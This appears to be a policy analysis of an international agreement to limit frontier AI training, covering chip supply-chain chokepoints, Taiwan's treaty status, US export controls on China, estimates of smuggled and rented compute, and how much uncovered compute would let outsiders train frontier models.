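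HBM and advanced packaging are also useful points of control because manufacturers make them almost exclusively for AI. By contrast, the four designers used about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, and the rest went into products such as phones, PCs and networking equipment. Inspectors enforcing a limit on advanced wafers would therefore have to tell AI chips from phone chips, while a limit on HBM would leave phones almost unaffected.

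The list of necessary states may change with the technology. Huawei's plan to stack circuits depends on machines that bond two wafers together. The main supplier, EV Group, is Austrian, and American controls do not cover its machines. The Dutch company Besi makes a related type of machine. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of its sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first six months of that year. An agreement that fixed its list of supplier states in 2026 could leave out Austria, as the test ban's list left out the United Arab Emirates.

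### How quickly a cut-off takes effect

A cut-off stops outsiders from getting new chips but does not affect the chips they already have. Suppose China stays outside an agreement with 10% of the world's compute and gets no more. If everyone else keeps buying and the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, China's share falls to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. If the agreement also stops members from adding chips, China's share stays at 10%.

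How quickly a cutoff takes effect depends on where in the supply chain the coalition acts. Stopping sales of finished chips works at once. Stopping memory sales takes months, because production is already under way. Stopping sales of lithography machines takes years, because factories keep using the machines they have. SMIC, for example, makes AI chips today with older ASML machines.

Buyers also stockpile when they expect a cut-off. Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before American export controls blocked such sales. Those purchases helped sustain Huawei's output for nearly two years. If states negotiated a treaty in public for two years, outsiders would have much longer to prepare, unless the supplier states limited sales during the talks.

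### Headquarters, factories and governments

Market share statistics usually count a company's output under the country where it is headquartered, so South Korea's share of the memory market includes chips that Samsung and SK Hynix make in China. South Korea can give orders to the parent companies, but China controls the plants. TSMC has begun making chips in the United States, and as its plants there grow, the American government will gain direct authority over production that the statistics credit to Taiwan.

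Governments may also overlook suppliers on their own territory. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centres, and find that about a third appear in none of the 117 policy documents they reviewed. There may therefore be more bottleneck suppliers than the famous companies usually listed, and negotiators would need to survey the chain before deciding which states to name.

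### Taiwan

Despite its role in chipmaking, Taiwan cannot join most treaties, because they are open only to states that the United Nations recognises. The UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and the UN Secretary-General, who receives ratifications for many treaties, would not accept one from Taipei. China would probably also reject any text that treated Taiwan as a state.

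This could make a share rule based on chip production impossible to meet. If a treaty required ratification by states with half of the world's leading AI chip production, every state could ratify and still fall short, unless the rule credited TSMC's output to someone else. Crediting it to Beijing would give China a veto over production it does not control. Crediting each chip to its designer's country would avoid the problem but give the United States most of the total.

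Other international arrangements have found ways to include Taiwan without settling its status:

- **Membership under another name.** Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and was among the first participants in the Information Technology Agreement. A Pacific tuna treaty lets it take part in decisions as a "fishing entity". An AI agreement could create a similar category for chip-producing territories.
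- **A three-way inspection agreement.** Taiwan lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency in the early 1970s, but the agency still inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. This is the closest precedent for inspecting chip factories.
- **A parallel agreement.** The United States deals with Taiwan through nominally private offices in Washington and Taipei. These could sign a commitment that copies the treaty's terms.
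- **Compliance from outside.** A clause like the Montreal Protocol's exemption for compliant non-members would let TSMC keep buying from and selling to members.

The coalition could also use TSMC's suppliers to hold it to the limits. TSMC needs Dutch lithography machines and American software and equipment, so the Dutch and US governments could allow sales only if TSMC complied. This would work even if Taiwan didn't sign the agreement, but inspectors would still need Taiwan's permission to enter the factories. Taiwan might hesitate to give permission if the agreement reduced chip output, because other countries' dependence on its factories gives them a reason to defend Taiwan.

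The inspection agreement looks like the best model if China is also to join, because Beijing has tolerated the nuclear version for decades and it does not require Taiwan to be a member. If China stays out, membership under another name would be better, because it would give Taiwan a vote on rules that apply mainly to its own industry.

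## Frontier laboratories outside the coalition and what export controls have done

A coalition of US-aligned states and Taiwan would control most chips and chip factories, but it would not include China's laboratories, which are only months behind the leaders. Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow those laboratories by restricting their access to chips. These restrictions are the closest thing so far to a test of what a coalition can do without China.

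### The laboratories and their lags

Frontier laboratories, those within about a year of the best, are in two countries or perhaps three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, where SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) and Meta are also building very large models. China has at least four: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. France's Mistral is a borderline case. Some laboratories are hard to assign to a single country, since Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and Britain.

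Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capability score. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap of four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI used a method from school examinations, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks the models get right. The best American model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model. On CAISI's scale, that means GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

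DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that are not public. The gap also varies widely by subject. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both solved 96% of the problems from one mathematics contest, but on a set of hacking challenges GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek's model about 32%.

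The gap looked smaller in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the top American models in front-end coding tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) compared K3 with American models on two indexes and got very different estimates of how far behind it was.

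| Model | Months behind | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI's index |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | CAISI's tests |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2 | DeepSeek's own results |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Epoch AI's index, preliminary score |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Artificial Analysis index |
| Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 | About 8 | Epoch AI's index |

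The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding tasks, which Kimi K3 does well. Epoch AI's index accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark, so it is a better guide to general ability. Neither is ideal for an agreement mainly concerned with cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model's cyber capabilities significantly below those of the latest American models. In July 2026, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar overall to an American model from December 2025.

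The figure for Mistral comes from comparing its score of 134.9 with Epoch AI's record of the frontier, which passed that level in September 2024. The figure is old and imprecise, and Mistral could have fallen more than a year behind since then.

Chinese state media prefer to report the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%, the lowest on record, but a small difference in scores can represent months of work. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored about 3% lower than Anthropic's Fable 5, which is nearly four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

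### Who trains the largest models

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, dividing a model's compute equally when its developers come from several countries. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total. It covers only models with a published estimate, and many recent ones have none.

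The two countries' shares are far from equal. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, while Alibaba used 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max, about a thirty-third as much. Both figures are speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months after Grok 4, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. It scored lower than Grok 4, by about as much as the frontier advances in two months.

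A treaty that identified frontier laboratories by the size of their training runs could therefore miss some of them. By Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, a cut-off of 10^25 FLOP would have missed DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, although each had a model within about a year of the frontier. The draft treaty that would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP would have caught all three.

### Why nine laboratories out of ten may not be enough

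An agreement that covers more laboratories can gain less time, because the time gained depends on how far behind the closest outside laboratory is. Suppose nine of the world's ten frontier laboratories agree to stop, and the tenth is six weeks behind the leader. If the tenth keeps up its pace, it will reach the old frontier in six weeks and then move past it, even though the agreement covers 90% of the laboratories. If only the leader stopped and the other nine were all two years behind, the agreement would gain two years while covering 10% of the laboratories.

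The time an agreement gains depends on the most advanced laboratory outside it. Persuading three of China's four frontier laboratories to join would achieve little if the fourth were the most advanced. The number of laboratories that join is more informative for an agreement on safety standards.

Most published lags are backward-looking, measuring how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the follower's best one today. An agreement to stop requires a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the point where the leaders stopped, which can be a different length of time. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, by March 2027, a lag of 11 months. Moonshot's own trend gave about eight and a half months. Both are longer than Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, though not far from the six months that Scher and colleagues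 expected a lone American pause to last.

Such forecasts assume that the leaders keep advancing. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly by training on their outputs (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026), and can also build on models that other developers release openly. If the leaders stopped, the followers would soon have nothing newer to copy and might take longer to advance than their trend suggests. Public release dates also understate the lead, since Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

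### The chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. American rules also prevent Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made abroad, for example by TSMC in Taiwan. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
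| October 2022 | The United States bans exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| July and September 2023 | Japan, then the Netherlands, starts requiring licences for more types of advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | The United States tightens the limits on chips |
| December 2024 | The United States restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | The United States requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 |
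| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China then limits H20 imports |
| December 2025 | President Trump's administration announces that it will allow sales of the H200 |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries |

Nvidia twice designed chips to fit just within US export limits. The first rule restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,500 of them in a year, equivalent to 155,000 H100s, before the United States restricted those chips too. Nvidia then reduced the arithmetic speed instead and produced the H20. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100s.

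The H200 is a much larger concession, with over six times the H20's processing power. McGuire reports that the administration approved it partly because it feared Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. He calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically in a year until at least 2028. In the spring of 2026 the orders were still waiting on regulators, according to ChinaTalk. But Gerut (2026) notes in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that Nvidia was starting production for China.

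These reversals show how much the controls depended on one government. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own companies' equipment, but they had no vote on which American chips China could buy. The United States also reversed its policy on countries other than China. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026. A treaty could make such changes harder by requiring the other members' consent.

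### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the compute in China and 3% of the world's.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so the researchers estimated the total separately from each end. For the supply end, they added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involved a college student with six A100s. The two largest, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the 282,000.

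Epoch AI reduced these figures to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then raised them to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a middle value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000.

For the Chinese end, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. They assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, with a wider range for 2025, and that a typical seller handled about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Adding an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports gave an estimate of 700,000 chips. The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the one from the supply end because its cases are better documented.

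ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000, but well within Epoch AI's range. Both estimates build on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. One new case can also change an estimate substantially. News of the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

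Customs records provide a more independent check. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. If the unmatched servers contained the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, they would be equivalent to about 180,000 H100s, more than a quarter of the median smuggling estimate. However, the gap might also exist because the two countries classified some goods differently, or recorded a different country of origin for goods that only passed through Malaysia.

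C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, also found a consistent pattern of chip diversion in six months of government records. The group says its count almost certainly understates the true volume, because the count includes only chips that documents mention explicitly.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies often had no need to smuggle chips, because until November 2026 they could generally rent them abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that these rentals were their largest source of compute.

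| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figure for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk started with known projects, the most important being a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor involving ByteDance and Oracle. It estimated a range for each project and scaled up the sum to allow for undiscovered ones. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute needed to train and run China's models, reached almost the same total of 2.8 million.

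About two-thirds of this compute came from foreign suppliers, so the coalition could in principle have withheld it. The other third came from Chinese suppliers but also included foreign parts, since Huawei used processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of delays in sending data over long distances. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models there and take them home. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such a delay would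 be surprising if Moonshot used that compute only to serve customers.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier project uses, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

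### What the controls achieved

The controls almost certainly reduced China's compute. McGuire notes that China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls began, but has received only about 10% of the compute acquired worldwide since 2022. China's share would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because American companies' spending on AI grew so fast. But smugglers charged up to twice the normal price for chips, which suggests Chinese buyers wanted many more than they could get legally.

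The effect on Chinese models is much harder to see. They have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, and the estimates for 2026 fall on both sides of that figure. If the controls were steadily setting Chinese laboratories back, the lag should have grown by now.

McGuire argues that the controls work and should be tighter. In his view, Chinese laboratories stayed close because they could still smuggle, rent or legally buy so many chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to compute is its greatest constraint. The estimates of where Chinese laboratories' compute came from support McGuire's view, as does Moonshot's forecast.

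Critics argue that the controls sped up the growth of China's own chip industry. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei customers and money for research. China's decision to limit H20 imports after the United States allowed them again fits this account, although McGuire thinks it was a negotiating tactic. The controls could well have increased Chinese production and still left China with less compute overall, since Huawei makes so little compared with Nvidia. The harm to a coalition would come later, because it can cut off imported and rented chips but not chips that China makes for itself.

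Another possibility is that compute matters less than the designers of the controls supposed. Kimi K2's results on a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute are good evidence for this. But catching up takes less compute than leading, because the leaders have already run the failed experiments and shown what is possible. A laboratory that stays seven months behind with little compute could still need a great deal to take the lead. Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, which comparisons of the best models leave out.

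The evidence suggests that the controls were useful but porous, though it does not show how far tighter controls would have set Chinese laboratories back. The November 2026 rule should provide a better test, but American companies have meanwhile been making it harder to train on their models' answers. The Business Times reports that this is part of the reason Z.ai's next flagship model is late, and that the new limits on compute could delay it further. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be difficult to tell which measure was responsible.

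### Controls without restraint

The United States designed these controls to gain an advantage, not to make AI development safer. McGuire describes their goal as maximising the American lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issues the rules, presented the latest one as protecting national security and restated its commitment to spreading American technology around the world (BIS, 2026). None of the controls limited what American laboratories could train.

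The export controls on China are a poor guide to an agreement that restrains its own members. The United States could accept a Chinese lag of seven months because its own laboratories kept advancing. If they had stopped, a Chinese laboratory would have caught up in seven months. A coalition that halted development would have to hold outsiders back much more effectively than the controls did, because its own progress would do less to keep it ahead.

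Under the export controls, China could not regain access to chips by accepting limits on its laboratories. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions pushed states to join because a state could escape them by joining or by proving that it complied. The chip controls were closer to an embargo, so China's response to them is weak evidence of whether it would accept inspections and training limits in return for chips.

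## What the uncovered remainder could still train

China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its best laboratories have stayed within months of the leaders. Converting that percentage into the time outsiders would need for a particular training run helps show what they could do with a remainder of that size.

### From a percentage to a training time

A training run requires a certain amount of arithmetic, and the chips outside an agreement can do only so much of it each second. If outsiders pooled all their chips, the run would take

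T = C ÷ (N × u × f × h)

where C is the run's total FLOP, N is the world's stock in H100-equivalents, u is the uncovered share, f is the FLOP per second of one H100 at full speed, and h is the utilisation, the fraction of full speed that chips reach in practice. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend part of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large sites accounted for about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. That figure may be too high for July because some of the sites were still under construction, but it is reasonable for December. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that sellers had delivered 20 million H100-equivalents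 by the end of 2025, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring that to about 47 million now.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 40% is a common assumption for utilisation. On these figures, all the world's chips together would finish a run of that size in about eight hours.

| Uncovered share | H100-equivalents outside | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Largest run in nine months (FLOP) |
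| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.4 million | 3.3 days | 4 × 10^28 |
| 1% | 440,000 | 33 days | 4 × 10^27 |
| 0.1% | 44,000 | 11 months | 4 × 10^26 |
| 0.018% | 7,900 | 5 years | 7.5 × 10^25 |

If an agreement covered 99% of the world's compute, outsiders could still complete this run in about a month. To make the run take five years, the agreement would have to cover 99.98%, leaving outsiders no more than about 8,000 chips.

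More recent inputs give nearly the same times. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, twice the Grok 4 estimate. But an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which leading laboratories now widely use for training, so the two changes cancel out. A comment on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and three months on a 300-megawatt cluster.

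If an agreement covered 90% of compute, poor engineering outside it would not slow training enough for the agreement to work. The remaining 10% would take a year to complete the training run only if its utilisation fell from 40% to below 0.4%.

The choice of training run matters much more. The 7,900 chips that would need five years to train Grok 4 could train a model with the estimated training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in 15 days. A better model also doesn't always need a larger run. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

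### A project needs more than one run

A developer rarely gets a frontier model right the first time, so it tests ideas in smaller runs. It also needs chips to run the finished model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for training, experiments and running models in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | As share of a 44 million stock |
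| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.0% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.6% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.3% |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.4% |

OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving about a billion users. An outsider that wanted a dangerous system and had no customers would need only the research compute. Matching OpenAI's research capacity of a year ago would take about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of today's global stock. By this measure, coverage would have to reach about 98% to keep outsiders from assembling one such project, since 90% coverage would leave them enough compute for five.

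A 1% remainder looks less threatening when measured by research compute than by training time. It could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a month, but it would have only half of OpenAI's 2025 research capacity for the experiments beforehand. That is still more than OpenAI's entire compute at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI estimates at 386,000 H100-equivalents. A follower also needs fewer experiments than the leaders did.

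Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to roughly quadruple in 2026, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Outsiders with 4.4 million could struggle to overtake OpenAI, but they would have far more than they need to reproduce its 2025 work. A 10% remainder is therefore a much bigger problem for an agreement that stops the leading companies than for one that lets them continue.

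Some harms require no new training. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A limit on compute does little against this kind of harm once the model is public, and running models keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year.

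### The largest pools outside

No single actor outside the agreement controls all the uncovered compute. China's compute is spread across many companies and buildings, so the largest site is a better guide than the total to what one project could train without anyone else's cooperation.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's biggest data centres, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips would have filled the buildings. The three operating buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. After a broad search of Chinese data centres, they thought only two others were likely to match or slightly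 exceed the campus. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, has about 14 times as much compute as the Huawei campus.

Horinger has less than 0.2% of the world's stock and about 2% of China's. By the formula, the Grok 4 run would take about six months there, with an uncertainty range of three and a half to 13 months, compared with about three days if all of China's compute were at one site. The division of Chinese compute among sites therefore provides real protection, but not enough for a long ban. In practice the run would probably take longer, because Horinger serves a variety of customers and DeepSeek has failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips before. At 20% utilisation, it would take a year.

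Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 104,000 H100-equivalents when a fourth building opens, probably in late December 2026. It projects 141,000 in early 2028, when Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips should fill a fifth building. With 141,000, the Grok 4 training run would take less than three and a half months.

The largest pool of compute available to an outsider may be inside the coalition. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a forecast that China's remote access to foreign cloud compute would rise from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the November 2026 US rule restricting this access. A million rented H100s could complete the Grok 4 training run in two weeks. An agreement that counted compute by location would record these chips as covered.

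Untraced chips pose a similar problem. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate suggests that a million would remain unaccounted for. A single developer who controlled them all could do the same run in the same two weeks. They are probably scattered among many owners, but inspectors cannot confirm that without finding them.

### Training over distant sites

Scattered ownership offers less protection if a developer can train one model across many sites. During training, chips must frequently exchange updates so that they all keep working on the same model. Slow connections lower utilisation by leaving chips idle while they wait for these updates.

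China opened a network linking computing centres in 40 cities in December 2025. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports a claim that the network is 98% as efficient as a single data centre. Introl is a commercial vendor, and the claim is hard to assess because efficiency depends heavily on the task. A completed frontier model trained on the network would be much better evidence.

Ten sites with 44,000 H100-equivalents each could complete the Grok 4 training run in 33 days if they worked together as efficiently as a single site. At a quarter of that efficiency, they would need about four and a half months, so a determined outsider would not need anything near 98%. Experiments are even easier to spread across sites, because each one can run on its own site without waiting for the others. They used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

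Small sites are also harder to find. Satellite images don't reliably show a site with 5,000 H100s, and sixteen such sites would together match Horinger.

Companies inside the coalition have their own reasons to improve these methods. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach their maximum economical length, about nine months, around 2027. Developers that want larger runs will then need more chips, which they could get by spreading a run across clusters. If they publish the techniques, outsiders can use them too.

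### The compute required falls every year

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. If the compute required falls by a factor of *a* each year, the number of chips that can safely remain outside an agreement falls by the same factor.

Estimates of that factor vary widely.

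| Source | Fall in compute required per year | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 study by Ho and colleagues | 3× | The first stage of training, 2012–2023 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | Prices of open models, after removing cheaper hardware |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | Length of tasks that two families of models can do |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | All training, best guess |
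| MIRI | 20× (2× to 200×) | Matching capabilities that already exist |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. This is the rate that matters most for outsiders. For each level of capability in 2023–2025, the paper fits a line through the models that set a new record for low training compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average falls 60-fold. After considering earlier work, MIRI expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year.

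These fast estimates rest on very little data. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), notes that the same line-fitting method can give absurd figures, such as 30,000-fold a year, because only a handful of models determine each line. Developers may also tune models to do well on benchmarks. On the other hand, the 3× figure from 2024 leaves out the later stages of training, which have driven much of the recent improvement. Ho reports a criticism that his earlier estimate could be up to nine times too fast, but still settles on about 10×. That is a reasonable central figure for planning, with a wide margin on both sides. The slower rates remain plausible, because *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets 3.5× by a different method.

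An uncovered remainder of 40,000 H100-equivalents would need a full year to complete the Grok 4 training run. The next table starts from that figure and shows the size of remainder that would need a year to reach the same capability at later dates. The brackets show how much of a fixed stock of 44 million H100-equivalents the agreement would have to cover to leave only that remainder.

| Years from now | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 20× a year |
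| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40,000 (99.91%) | 40,000 (99.91%) | 40,000 (99.91%) |
| 1 | 13,000 (99.97%) | 4,000 (99.99%) | 2,000 (99.995%) |
| 2 | 4,400 (99.99%) | 400 (99.999%) | 100 (99.9998%) |

At the central rate, Horinger's current chips would be about 200 times too many in two years. If the world's stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, the percentage of chips requiring supervision would rise even faster, but the number that could be left unsupervised would stay as in the table. A treaty would therefore do better to limit the number of unsupervised chips than to set a percentage.

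Progress also changes how an outsider would use a fixed supply of chips. A run that starts later can use better methods, so a very long run achieves less than a shorter one that begins near the end of the period. With progress of 3× a year and no new hardware, the best length is 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 11 months. An outsider with 8,000 chips and five years would therefore do best to spend the first four years on research and smaller models, then train for 11 months. That final run would be worth about 16 times as much as a single five-year run with today's methods, so even 99.98% coverage would not hold outsiders at the Grok 4 level for five years.

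Progress could be slower for outsiders than these estimates suggest, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. Ho cites experiments in which switching from an older network design to a modern one cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP but 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. An outsider with few chips would miss part of such gains, although the experiments used tiny models and their results may not carry over to the frontier.

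If an agreement stopped the leaders, outsiders would also have no newer models to learn from. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger one's answers, can save a lot of compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. A ban that also restricted research on training methods might slow progress further, at least among its members.

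### The main unknown

All of these calculations use an existing model, Grok 4, as the benchmark, and it did not cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a system that could cause one, and the required coverage depends on that amount more than on any other quantity in the formula.

| Compute the system needs (FLOP) | Remainder that would need a year | Required coverage |
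| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 | 790 | 99.998% |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 99.98% |
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 99.8% |
| 10^28 | 790,000 | 98.2% |
| 10^29 | 7.9 million | 82% |

A coalition of every country except China would have about 90% of the world's compute. That would keep the dangerous system at least a year away only if training it with present methods took more than about 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 55 times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Frontier runs have been growing about fivefold a year and at that pace would reach this size in about two and a half years. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum analysis, projects a run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028. If that much compute were enough to train the dangerous system, the coalition would need 96% of the world's compute to keep it at least a year away.

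Estimates of the requirement have not narrowed it much. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calculates an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI with economic effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Epoch AI thought this bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, assuming that current kinds of language model remain dominant. If the requirement were three orders of magnitude lower, the required coverage would rise from 82% to 99.98%. A dangerous system might also depend more on the later stages of training, or on thousands of copies working together, than on the size of one run.

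Governments could start with a strict limit and relax it as they learn more. Starting with a loose limit and tightening it later is riskier, because they would discover that it was too loose only after someone had trained a system it should have prevented.

### Which aims can tolerate a remainder

An agreement that aims to keep its members ahead can tolerate leaving 10% of compute uncovered. Members would then have nine times as much compute as outsiders. If everyone learns the same methods, outsiders would need two years to reach the members' current level at a growth rate of 3× a year, and about 11 months at 10×. China's lag has averaged seven months, which fits the faster rate better. The lead lasts only while members keep training and outsiders do not gain chips faster than members do.

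Common safety standards can also work with a remainder of this size, because they protect members' own users whatever outsiders do. But they would offer little protection against an outsider that wanted to cause harm, particularly if its models were free to download.

Raising coverage from 90% to 95% would help a temporary halt only if the extra 5% included the most advanced outsider's chips or limited how much compute it could rent. Otherwise, members would give up more of their own compute without gaining any time.

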